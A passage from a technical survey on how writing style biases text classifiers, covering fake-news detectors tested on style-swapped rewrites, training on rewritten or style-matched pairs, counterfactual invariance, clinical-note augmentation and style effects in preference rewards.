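| High-scoring pages only | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Low-scoring pages with rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Low-scoring pages only | 35.2 | 15.1 |

For the larger model, rewriting added 2.5 points to the high-scoring set and 0.6 to the low-scoring one. (Almeida and colleagues emphasise a gain of 3.4 for the high-scoring set, but that figure compares the models after 30 billion tokens of training, when the model without rewrites had passed its peak.) If pages had scored low mainly because of their style, rewriting should have brought the low-scoring set close to the high-scoring one. Even after rewriting, it stayed 2.7 points below the unrewritten high-scoring set. The scores must therefore reflect something that a small rewriting model can't supply, such as topic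 or substance. The gap was widest on exam questions, where, with rewrites, the model trained on high-scoring pages scored 34.1 and the one trained on low-scoring pages scored 21.3.

These results come from single training runs, and the smaller model shows no such pattern. Its best score with untouched low-scoring pages equalled its best with rewritten high-scoring ones. The runs without rewrites also repeated the same 10 billion tokens up to four times, while the others had about 40 billion different ones. Almeida and colleagues argue that variety can't be the whole explanation, because the low-scoring set gained just as much variety and improved far less. Their argument assumes that new versions of an uninformative page help as much as new versions of an informative one. They also mention REWIRE, whose developers rewrote pages that filters would normally discard and mixed them with good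 ones. The developers reported consistent improvements, which suggests that some rejected pages are useful once rewritten.

A developer who trains on pages without rewriting them has more reason to consider style when selecting them, but casual writing is still useful. Maini and colleagues kept the original web pages in their mixture because a model also has to handle typos and informal language, and models trained only on paraphrases became worse at predicting several kinds of text. In the Portuguese study, the larger model did best on social media tasks after training on low-scoring pages that had not been rewritten.

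A developer could measure how much style matters in training by training identical models on equal amounts of text from each of the four cells of the style-swap test and comparing the results. If the model trained on strong casual text did better than the one trained on weak expert text, a filter that ranks weak expert text higher would be choosing the worse training data.

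## Results for classifiers of reliable and unreliable news

Rewriting a news story in another style still misleads classifiers that try to separate real news from fake. In a test from *MANTIS* (2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote fake stories in the style of a mainstream newsroom and real stories in the style of a tabloid, with strict instructions to preserve the claims. On political stories, the F1 score of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, fell from 89.8 to 81.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model that received only a prompt, fell from 80.4 to 60.9. On celebrity news, the two models lost only about 1 and 3 points. (F1 combines precision and recall, averaged here over real and fake stories. The test sets contain equal numbers of each, so guessing gives about 50.)

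This is close to the two-way test, with fake stories as the weak content and real stories as the strong content. Many news datasets also use source labels.

### Labels that come from the publisher

Makers of large datasets often label every article with its publisher's existing rating so that they don't have to check articles one by one. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sound Daily Mail report about a lawsuit, which is labelled unreliable because the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates the newspaper low for factual reporting.

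They trained RoBERTa on NELA, a large collection with labels of this kind, and tested it in three ways:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random split, with the same publishers in training and test | 96.94% |
| Publishers absent from training | 80.36% |
| Random split, with the labels shuffled among publishers | 95.04% |

After the shuffle, the labels were unrelated to reliability, so a classifier could predict them only by recognising the publisher. RoBERTa predicted the shuffled labels almost as accurately as the true ones. Its 97% accuracy is therefore not evidence that it can judge reliability. The 80% accuracy for new publishers is an average over five splits, which ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Accuracy was higher for publishers that resembled a training-set publisher with the same label.

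A classifier could recognise a publisher by its topics or recurring names as well as its style. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, looked for the cues in ISOT, a popular dataset with real news from Reuters and fake news from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed duplicates, subject labels and the word "Reuters", and a simple word-based classifier still reached an F1 of 98.1 for the fake class. Without the 1,000 most informative words, it reached 92.6. Verma concludes that the shortcut is a "register" rather than a token, by which he means house style, such as the "said" and weekday names of a news agency or the "featured image" of a website. But he didn't rewrite any articles, so topic may explain part of the result.

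A more capable model relied on these cues more. DistilBERT beat the best word-based classifier on a random split, but when the topics changed it lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of ranking), compared with 5.2 for the simpler model. On LIAR, a set of political statements individually judged by fact-checkers, every classifier trained on ISOT had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so the difference in length probably contributed to the low scores.

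Testing on later articles doesn't expose the problem, because house style changes slowly. Verma found almost no drop in performance over time within ISOT, and Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend over a year of newer articles. A classifier can avoid the drop on new publishers, though. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses genre, topic and persuasion techniques. It did about as well on unseen sources as on a random split, though neither result was high.

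The rewriting experiments below use three datasets, and only one of them seems to have source labels:

| Dataset | Subject | What the label judges |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Politics | The article, according to fact-checkers |
| GossipCop | Celebrities | The article, according to fact-checkers |
| LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) | Mostly politics | Almost certainly the publisher |

PolitiFact and GossipCop make up FakeNewsNet, a collection that Zhou and colleagues list as having article-level labels. The evidence for LUN is indirect. Its unreliable articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, and the papers that use it discuss these types in terms of the news sites that publish them.

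### The SheepDog test

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested 13 classifiers on all three datasets. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, rewrite the fake test articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The prompt named the publisher but included no rule about preserving claims. All 13 classifiers did worse on the swapped articles in every dataset. These are the F1 scores for RoBERTa:

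| Dataset | Original articles | Swapped articles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 76.17 | 11.23 |
| GossipCop | 74.05 | 71.00 | 3.05 |
| LUN | 82.12 | 52.47 | 29.65 |

The largest fall was 38.33 points, for Llama 2 on LUN. Llama 2 was only prompted, not trained on the dataset, so source labels can't be the only cause of a style effect.

Wu and colleagues also replaced CNN with the New York Times, and the National Enquirer with The Sun, a British tabloid. For RoBERTa on LUN, changing the mainstream outlet moved F1 by about 1 point, while changing the tabloid moved it by about 16. Much of the drop in F1 on LUN therefore seems to come from real news in tabloid style.

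#### Why LUN falls furthest

According to Wu and colleagues, the publishers in LUN's test set don't appear in its training set. RoBERTa can learn both the house styles of particular publishers and the broader styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, but only the broader styles help it classify articles from new publishers. This would explain why it scores only 82 on the original articles. Rewriting the articles reverses the broader styles, so the cues that worked on the originals now lead RoBERTa to the wrong answer.

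Their description of the data is inconsistent, because elsewhere they say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets. RoBERTa's score of 82 on LUN suggests that the publishers were separate, since on NELA it reached 97% accuracy with shared publishers and 80% with separate ones.

The labels may also affect the results. If LUN labels every article by its publisher, house style predicts the label well. Fact-checkers' verdicts on single articles should correlate less with style. On FakeNewsNet, most of the words that Zhou and colleagues found most indicative of unreliable articles were celebrities' names, which rewriting the style leaves in place. This could be why GossipCop scores hardly fell. But the three datasets differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labels.

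Given its score of 52 on LUN, RoBERTa probably used a mixture of style and content, or else the rewrites changed the style only partly. If it had used only style, and the rewrites had reversed the style completely, it would have got nearly every article wrong. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result like this for DeBERTa, a similar model. A language model rewrote articles from 16 datasets in a formal or informal tone, so that each tone went with one label in training and the opposite label in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%.

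### Training on rewrites in both styles

Wu and colleagues call their remedy SheepDog. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in four tones, two that imitate reliable sources ("objective and professional" and "neutral") and two that imitate unreliable ones ("emotionally triggering" and "sensational"). The classifier trains on the original article and one randomly chosen rewrite of each type.

Let q be the classifier's predicted probabilities of "real" and "fake" for the original, q_R those for the reliable-style rewrite, and q_F those for the unreliable-style rewrite. The training loss is the sum of three parts:

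L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label for the original. L_style penalises disagreement between the original and its rewrites:

L_style = ½ [KL(q_R, q) + KL(q_F, q)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A classifier that relies on tone will give the three versions different probabilities, so its KL penalty will be greater than zero.

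L_attr trains the classifier to predict why an article is fake. For each fake article, GPT-3.5 chooses from four faults: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion. Real articles have none of these faults by definition. The classifier must predict the faults for the rewrites as well as for the original.

With RoBERTa as the underlying model, the F1 scores were:

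| Version and test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SheepDog, originals | 88.39 | 75.75 | 93.04 |
| Full SheepDog, swapped | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |
| Without the list of faults, swapped | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |
| Without rewrites, swapped | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |

SheepDog scores 33 points higher than plain RoBERTa on swapped LUN articles, and nearly all of the gain disappears without the rewrites. The list of faults adds less than a point. Removing the rewrites also removes the KL penalty, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the penalty and how much from training on more varied text.

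SheepDog also improved the score on original LUN articles by 11 points. If those articles came from publishers that were not in the training data, learning to ignore house style would help on them too. SheepDog helped less on the other two datasets. On PolitiFact, it narrowed the gap between original and swapped articles only from 11.2 points to 7.4.

### Doubts about the size of the gains

A single F1 score combines two kinds of error, accepting fake news as real and rejecting real news. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) reports them separately for SheepDog on PolitiFact. After the style swap with CNN and the National Enquirer, the share of articles SheepDog classified correctly fell from about 91% to 80% for real news and from about 88% to 82% for fake news. The swap therefore still increased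 both kinds of error, and the effect was apparently larger for real news, although the test set has only 45 articles of each kind.

GPT-3.5 wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, so SheepDog may have learned to handle GPT-3.5's imitation of tabloid style. SheepDog's score on swapped LUN articles depended heavily on the tones used in training. It was about 86 when "sensational" was the only unreliable tone and about 77 when "emotionally triggering" was. The sensational tone is probably closer to the National Enquirer's style. Reassuringly, the LUN score was still 81.87 when Llama 2 replaced GPT-3.5 as SheepDog's language model.

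Wu and colleagues reported a content check only for the objective rewrites, not for the sensational rewrites or the swapped test articles. GPT-3.5 extracted the central claim from one version of each article and judged whether the other version entailed it. It found entailment for 86% to 89% of articles, depending on the dataset and direction.

If a rewrite removes the false claim from a fake article, a classifier that calls the rewritten article real hasn't made a mistake. In the paper's own example, the original headline states that the police "busted" a president's daughter, but the objective version says only that her activities "raise concerns". The rewrite also adds "allegedly" to another accusation.

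#### SheepDog with other rewriters

*MANTIS* used stricter rewrites. GPT-5-mini had to keep names, numbers, dates, negations, sources and degrees of certainty, and was not told which articles were fake. Two people compared 60 rewrites with their originals and agreed that 58 preserved the factual claims. Half of the 60 were Chinese articles that another model had rewritten.

On these rewrites of PolitiFact, SheepDog scored 79.8 and plain RoBERTa 81.5. The difference is only one or two of the 90 test articles, but SheepDog no longer had its earlier lead of almost 5 points. On GossipCop, which has 1,584 test articles, SheepDog kept a lead of 2.7 points. *MANTIS* does not include LUN, so SheepDog's largest gain, on LUN, remains untested with a newer rewriter.

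Tahmasebi and colleagues found a much worse failure when they used a language model to rewrite every test article in a neutral tone. On GossipCop, SheepDog then classified 93% of the real articles as fake, and its F1 fell to 39.6. Neutral tone alone probably didn't cause this, since SheepDog was trained on neutral rewrites of both real and fake articles. It may have reacted to traces of an unfamiliar rewriting model. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which detectors misclassified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Rewriting each article in its original register as a control would help test this explanation.

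The emotional tone test in *MANTIS* could not have revealed this failure because it made the fake articles neutral and the real ones more emotional. SheepDog's score on GossipCop barely changed.

### Models that only receive a prompt

Changes of style also affect language models that classify news from a prompt, even though these models have not learned from the datasets' labels. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on SheepDog's swapped articles. On LUN, the accuracy of Llama 3 fell from 86.9% to 37.1% on the most damaging of the four sets. All three models did worse than guessing on the most damaging set for each dataset. On LUN, their confidence stayed near 95%, so a user could not have used it to detect the drop in accuracy.

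Singh and colleagues also measured each tone separately, using SheepDog's training rewrites. Objective and neutral rewrites lowered accuracy little, and on GossipCop accuracy rose slightly. Sensational and emotional rewrites reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Singh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's sensational prose makes every article look fake. They acknowledge that such unusual text might lower accuracy on any task. They could check this by having the models identify the topics of the same rewrites.

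Tahmasebi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with Llama 3.1. Neutral rewrites of PolitiFact articles lowered F1 more than positive or negative ones did, from 72.7 to 59.3. Of the 22 fake articles the model had originally caught, it now classified 10 as real, while only 5 of the 45 real articles switched to "fake". The two experiments used different rewriting instructions and different versions of Llama, so they don't settle whether a sober tone helps fake news more than a sensational tone hurts real news.

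In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, changes of tone had little effect on prompted models. However, the models' accuracy was only 54% to 59% before the changes, so it had little room to fall.

### Newer remedies

Tahmasebi and colleagues' system, AdSent, removes tone before classification by having a language model rewrite every article neutrally, both in training and in use. When *MANTIS* tested AdSent on style rewrites, its F1 stayed at 89.9 on PolitiFact but fell from 78.3 to 73.5 on GossipCop. The rewriting is also slow. On a set of Chinese news, AdSent needed 14 hours of processor time, compared with 10 minutes for a classifier that classifies the original articles directly. If the language model changes a claim, the classifier doesn't receive the original claim.

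The remedy in *MANTIS* is to prepare six versions of each article before training, which vary in style, emotion and how strongly they encourage sharing. At each step, the classifier trains on the original and whichever version it currently gets most wrong. It scored 90.7 on style rewrites of PolitiFact and 77.4 on those of GossipCop, compared with 79.8 and 75.8 for SheepDog.

Most of the improvement on PolitiFact comes from a larger model. SheepDog uses the small RoBERTa, while *MANTIS* uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Llama trained only on original articles scored 88.7 on the PolitiFact rewrites and 75.3 on the GossipCop ones. Training on rewrites added about 2 points on each dataset, far less than the 33 points SheepDog gained on LUN. But PolitiFact and GossipCop have article-level labels, and SheepDog's gains on them were also small.

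## Training a classifier on style-matched pairs

A developer can also use the rewrites from a style-swap test as training data, in three ways: add each style-swapped copy to the training set with its original label, penalise the classifier for scoring a text and its copy differently, or train it to tell strong content from weak within one register. Nearly all of the gain in SheepDog, the news classifier, came from rewrites, but it used them in several ways at once. Distinguishing the methods is useful because each trains the classifier to do something different.

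### Three uses and their losses

As before, f(x) is the log-odds score of a text x. We write x′ for the style-swapped copy of x. The label y is 1 for the expert source and 0 for the ordinary one. The usual training loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is −log σ(f(x)) when y is 1 and −log(1 − σ(f(x))) when y is 0.

Adding the copies with their original labels gives

L_copy = average of ½ [ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), y)]

The casual copy of a journal article keeps the label 1, and the formal copy of a forum post keeps the label 0. In the worked example with invented scores, a strong expert text has log-odds of 2.4 and its casual copy has −0.2. Their losses are 0.09 and 0.80, so the copy has far more influence on training than the original. The classifier learns that register does not predict the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses the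 same loss for any number of styles.

Penalising differences in score gives

L_penalty = average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ [f(x) − f(x′)]²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the same article and its copy, the squared difference is 2.6², or about 6.8. The copies need no labels here, so a developer can apply the penalty to unlabelled texts too. It teaches the classifier to ignore register, but nothing about what to use instead. A classifier that gave every text the same score would pay no penalty at all.

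Training on style-matched pairs gives

L_pair = average of −log σ(f(s) − f(w))

where s has strong content, w has weak content, and both are in the same register. Ideally they also answer the same question. If the score is the sum of a style part and a content part, the style part cancels in f(s) − f(w), so training changes only the content part. This loss therefore teaches the classifier to respond to content, but it can leave an existing style effect untouched. To get both results, the developer has to combine it with one of the other two losses.

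### What the copies do to the odds

Suppose that 90% of strong texts and 10% of weak ones are written in expert register, and that the labels match content quality. The table starts with 100 texts of each kind.

| Training set | Strong texts in expert register | Weak texts in expert register | Expert register adds | Casual register subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | ln 9 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
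| With copies of a random half | 95 of 150 | 55 of 150 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With copies of the weak texts only | 90 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| With copies of all texts | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | ln 1 = 0 | 0 |

The style effect is the sum of the last two columns, so it falls from 4.4 to 0 when every text has a copy. This assumes the rewriter changes the register of every copy. If a fifth of the copies stayed in their old register, expert register would still add about 0.3.

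In the first section's made-up example of a journal and a forum, the ideal classifier gave 0.5 to both a formal, unsound text and a casual, sound one. After training on a full set of copies, it would give 0.1 to the formal text and 0.9 to the casual one.

A developer can reach the same zero without rewriting by giving more weight to the rare texts. Here each formal weak text and each casual strong text would count nine times as much as a common one. This keeps machine-written text out of the training set, but it requires a register label for every text, and the result depends heavily on a small number of examples.

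Ravuru and Srivastava used a related method on their sentence-pair classifiers. For every label, they sampled equal numbers of texts with and without each misleading cue, then retrained the model's last layer. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test built to fool models that rely on words the two sentences share. The same method didn't help on sentiment data, where the classifier did not use the suspected cues. So it makes sense to run the style-swap test before trying to fix a classifier.

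### Traces of the rewriter as a shortcut

A developer who mainly worries about polished nonsense may want to rewrite only the weak texts. As the table shows, this halves the style effect. But a language model would then have written half of the weak texts and none of the strong ones. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) builds on findings that machine-written text has distinctive words, structure and meaning, and proposes a way to tell from a classifier's outputs whether the classifier was trained on such text.

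Suppose a trace of the rewriter, such as a phrase it overuses, occurs in 80% of rewrites and 2% of human texts. If we add one rewritten copy of each weak text to the training set, but none of the strong texts, the trace occurs in 41% of weak training texts and 2% of strong ones. It then lowers the log-odds that a text is strong by ln(0.41 / 0.02), or 3.0, which is more than expert register originally added. The classifier would therefore give a low score to an expert's article polished with the same language model.

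A one-way test that used only expert copies of weak texts could easily miss this. Those copies would score low, as they should, but because of the traces. Casual copies of strong texts would also score low when they should score high, which would reveal the problem.

Rewriting every text puts traces in half of the strong texts and half of the weak ones, so traces alone no longer predict the label. Traces combined with register still do:

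| | Strong texts | Weak texts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert register, original | 90 | 10 |
| Expert register, rewritten | 10 | 90 |
| Casual register, original | 10 | 90 |
| Casual register, rewritten | 90 | 10 |

A classifier that can combine the two cues can infer each text's original register. It could then rely on register as heavily as before on text written by people. The penalty on score differences doesn't prevent this, because a text and its copy have the same original register.

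The same-register rewrites described earlier as a control can solve this problem. The developer makes one for every text and penalises any difference in score among the original and its two rewrites. The original and its same-register rewrite differ only in the traces left by rewriting, and the two rewrites differ only in register, so a classifier that scores all three alike can't use either cue. Adding the same-register rewrites without the penalty isn't enough, because the originals would still be split 90 to 10.

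This calculation assumes an ideal classifier, and a small one may never learn the combination. Still, SheepDog did much worse on neutral rewrites by an unfamiliar model, which suggests that traces can matter in practice.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal formally. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as register, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else unchanged. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

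f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

In the terms used here, the style effect is zero for every text, not just on average.

Veitch and colleagues wanted to train such classifiers without rewrites, which were hard to produce at the time. They worked out what an invariant classifier's scores must look like on ordinary data, and found that it depends on how the labels arise:

- If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes to explain it, the scores must be independent of Z among texts with the same label.
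- If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links the label to Z, the scores must be independent of Z over all texts.

They then added a penalty for breaking whichever condition applied.

The experiments used Amazon reviews, with customers' ratings, helpfulness votes and product categories as labels. In one, the researchers added a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" so that it correlated with the star rating. When they switched the suffixes in test reviews, the classifier trained with the right penalty changed its prediction for 1.4% of them. With the wrong penalty, it changed its prediction for at least 2.8%, and applying that penalty strongly badly hurt accuracy. In another experiment, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in wording than no penalty did.

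Source labels don't fit neatly into either case. A journal shapes its articles through editing, but it also accepts them partly because of how they read. Even a well-chosen penalty of this kind can do harm. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards useful information when a common cause links Z to parts of the text that Z doesn't affect. Expertise is such a cause, since it improves both content and register. The earlier classifier that uses only soundness still gives formal texts higher scores on average, so penalising that gap would push it to stop recognising sound texts.

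Comparing each text with its own rewrite avoids this difficulty because both have the same content. Veitch and colleagues describe this approach as enforcing invariance directly.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data remains the best invariant one when the link between label and Z changes. In their experiments, invariant classifiers did somewhat worse than ordinary ones on data like the training set, but better once the link had changed. So we can expect a small loss of accuracy on the original journal and forum. The loss is permanent if style contributes to what the developer wants. In their example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer review, which really is more helpful.

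### Clinical notes in other caregivers' styles

Feder and colleagues applied this idea to hospital records. Hospitals tend to send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier that should identify medical conditions in a note may learn to recognise the caregiver's style, which makes it do worse at another hospital. The labels came from annotation guidelines for medical conditions, and the caregiver corresponds to register here.

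The aim was to estimate the note that every other caregiver would have written about the same patient. Simple imitation is risky. For example, if one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model that copies that doctor's style may invent blood pressure readings.

Their main method therefore uses matched patients. For a given patient, it finds another with similar medications and lab results and the same initial caregiver, but whose discharge summary has a different author. It represents each note as an embedding and calculates

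estimated summary = first patient's earlier note + (second patient's summary − second patient's earlier note)

The difference in brackets represents what the other author's summary adds. This version doesn't use a language model to rewrite text, so its success only indirectly supports using style-swapped copies.

They trained on records from a Boston hospital and tested on records from three other institutions. Averaged over five runs, precision for medical conditions rose by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. A second task, finding demographic details left in anonymised notes, shows why the choice of test matters:

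| Training data | F1, same hospital | F1, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| With simple language-model augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| With matched estimates | 79.7 | 71.9 |

A developer who tested only on the same hospital's notes would have picked the simple augmentation, which was the worst of the three elsewhere.

In another experiment, Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the overall rating at 0.72, then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews to be more or less detailed, using matched reviews as examples. Accuracy after the correlation changed was 0.75 with these rewrites, 0.64 without rewrites and 0.68 with reweighting. Rewriting each review in the style of a randomly chosen one lowered accuracy to 0.62. However, the published prompt also includes an instruction to match the other review's rating, so some of those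 rewrites may have contradicted their labels. The comparison also isn't quite even, since the matched method had 2,537 rewrites and the random one 1,000. Mentioning food is also partly a matter of content rather than style.

#### How errors in the rewrites limit the gain

Feder and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a classifier when label and style are unrelated. It is the sum of four terms:

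- the error on the augmented training set
- a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of original texts
- the average distance between the rewrites in each style and real texts in that style
- a remainder that vanishes as the rewrites become perfect

Only the sampling term shrinks with more data. In a simulation where the augmentation covered about a fifth of the distance between styles, it still beat reweighting on small samples but did worse on large ones.

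A sample from their appendix shows how a rewritten copy can lose the evidence for its label. GPT-4 wrote a fictional discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, then rewrote it in another doctor's style. The rewrite calls him "middle-aged" and omits the hypertension and the X-ray findings. If the label were hypertension, the copy would still carry it, but nothing in the text would support it. Similarly, if a journal article lost its evidence when rewritten in a casual register, the copy would teach the classifier to treat unsupported claims as a sign of strong content.

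Later work guards against rewrites that change the content. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the rewriting model a list of terms it must keep exactly, then measures how many remain and how much unsupported information the model adds. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) generates several kinds of variant, including some in a social media register, and discards any that no longer fit their labels.

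### When edited training data fails to generalise

The best-known failures involve edits that change the correct label while keeping most of the wording. The originals and their edited versions resemble style-matched pairs more than style-swapped copies. Crowdworkers took pairs of sentences and edited one sentence in each pair so that, for example, it contradicted the other instead of following from it.

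Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared models trained on 8,300 examples that included such edits with models trained on 8,300 ordinary ones. The models trained on the edited set did no better on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other kinds of text, and did worse on a test with misleading negations. They did do better than models trained on only the 1,700 examples from which the edits were made, but adding new examples helped just as much as adding edits. One likely reason is that the edited set was more repetitive, with 42,500 different four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary set.

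Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, also found that if the edits change only some of the features that matter, the classifier learns to neglect the rest, because they stay the same while the label changes. In their simplified model, training on edited examples did worse than training without them when the edited features carried less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

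Real data showed the same pattern. A classifier trained on edits that inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on new edits of that kind, but only 55.0% on edits involving negation, where a classifier trained on ordinary data reached 69.3%. Training on edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction, because workers often made a contradiction by adding "not". On examples with misleading negations, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. Covering more types of edit helped even when the number of examples stayed the same.

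Style-matched pairs should include many kinds of weakness. If every weak text contains a wrong number, the classifier may learn to check numbers and neglect reasoning. Better sets would add texts with invalid inferences, missing qualifications and weak evidence, and some texts that were weak as originally written.

The finding also helps explain some successes. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the words that determine a label with their antonyms and reversed the label. Accuracy on edited texts written by people rose by 12% to 25%. Those test texts also had changed labels, so they were similar to the classifier's training data.

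Joshi and He distinguish these edits from ones that preserve the label, which make a classifier less sensitive to irrelevant features. Style-swapped copies preserve the label, so the failures don't apply to them directly, but a similar limit probably does. Training on copies that change vocabulary but keep length and layout won't remove any reliance on length and layout.

#### More varied edits

Several newer methods are meant to make edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser rewrites work better than minimal edits for sentiment classification, provided they stay fairly similar to the originals. In *COBA* (2025), Jin, Choi and colleagues break a text into short statements, change those that determine the label, keep those with misleading words, and have a language model write a new text from the result. They report better accuracy than earlier methods in most comparisons.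 They also found that the most important words seldom matched across four classifiers trained on the same film reviews, which suggests that pairs designed around one classifier's mistakes may not suit another.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) targets the two-word phrases that best predict a label and has a language model write examples in which those phrases appear with other labels. A panel of language models checks these examples, and training mixes them with ordinary ones so that the classifier doesn't lose what it had already learned.

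Even training on label-preserving changes may not transfer fully to other data. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) trained a language model to give the same answer from an original document and an altered one. This worked best on tests similar to the training data, but training the model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones transferred better to a different test set.

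### What swapping style leaves in place

Rewriting a text in another style doesn't change its topic. If 80% of the journal's texts and 20% of the forum's are about medicine, a medical topic adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the log-odds that a text came from the journal, both before and after the developer adds rewritten copies. Once register no longer predicts the source, topic may become the classifier's best remaining cue. The developer can remove this cue by pairing strong and weak texts on the same question or by sampling the same topics from both sources.

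A source label can be wrong for an individual text. An unsound journal article gets the expert label, and so does its casual copy, so the developer trains the classifier on the same mistake twice. Only grades for individual texts can correct this, so style-matched pairs should use them.

**Content that the model cannot evaluate.** A small classifier may be unable to distinguish true claims from false ones, or valid arguments from invalid ones. If it relied entirely on register, a full set of copies would cut its accuracy on the augmented data from 90% to 50%, and it would score every text at 0.5. That finding is useful, but it leaves the developer without a quality score. In practice, the classifier would probably rely on other cues, such as citations or the number of figures in a text. Style-matched pairs help only if the model can detect the difference between the two texts, so a larger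 model may be the only remedy.

Editing an answer's content to improve one aspect can also change irrelevant features, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* points out. For example, adding a missing qualification makes a text longer, so the strong texts in the pairs may be longer on average.

### A fair final test

The final test should differ from the training data in its sources, rewriter and kinds of weak content. The developer should also assign each original to training or testing before making any rewrites, so that no text has versions in both.

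A classifier trained on one journal and one forum should first be tested on others, because the hospital results show how misleading familiar sources can be. Each text needs an independent grade for its content. The style-swap test on these texts should use a language model from a different developer than the training rewriter's. If the style effect is small with the training rewriter and large with the new one, the classifier has probably learned to recognise traces left by the training rewriter.

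The classifier trained on style-matched pairs also needs to be compared with baselines. One is a classifier trained with extra ordinary texts, equal in number to the rewritten copies, which is the control that Huang and colleagues used. Another is a classifier trained with rewrites that keep the original register, so that it is trained on just as much machine-written text.

The content effect matters as much as the style effect in judging whether training helped. If training halves both effects in the worked example, from 2.6 to 1.3 for style and from 1.8 to 0.9 for content, the classifier has only compressed its scores. Style still accounts for 59% of the gap, and weak content in expert style still outranks strong content in casual style. A real improvement would be about 0.5 for style and 1.6 for content, where strong casual texts score 1.1 higher than weak expert ones.

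Swaps written by people are the best check against traces, since no language model was involved. The Merck Manuals provide some swaps for strong medical content. For weak content, the developer would have to pay writers who know the subject to turn poor forum posts into formal prose without improving the content. About a hundred swaps would be enough to detect a large style effect. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval would be the estimate plus or minus 0.3.

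## Removing style from a reward learned from preferred and rejected sources

Source labels can also come in pairs. In the delta learning of Geng and colleagues, the larger of two language models writes the chosen answer to each prompt and the smaller one writes the rejected answer. Other developers mark a reference (or "gold") answer as chosen and the model's own attempt at the same question as rejected. Nobody compares the two answers before labelling them, so the rejected one may be just as good.

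### From pairs to a reward

Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability before this training, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), so training makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The loss for style-matched pairs in the previous section has the same form, but here style doesn't cancel, because two different sources usually differ in style and the reward reflects that difference.

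Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single style feature predicts which answer is chosen. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who always picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, will be right 75% of the time. In general,

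accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_chosen − p_rejected|

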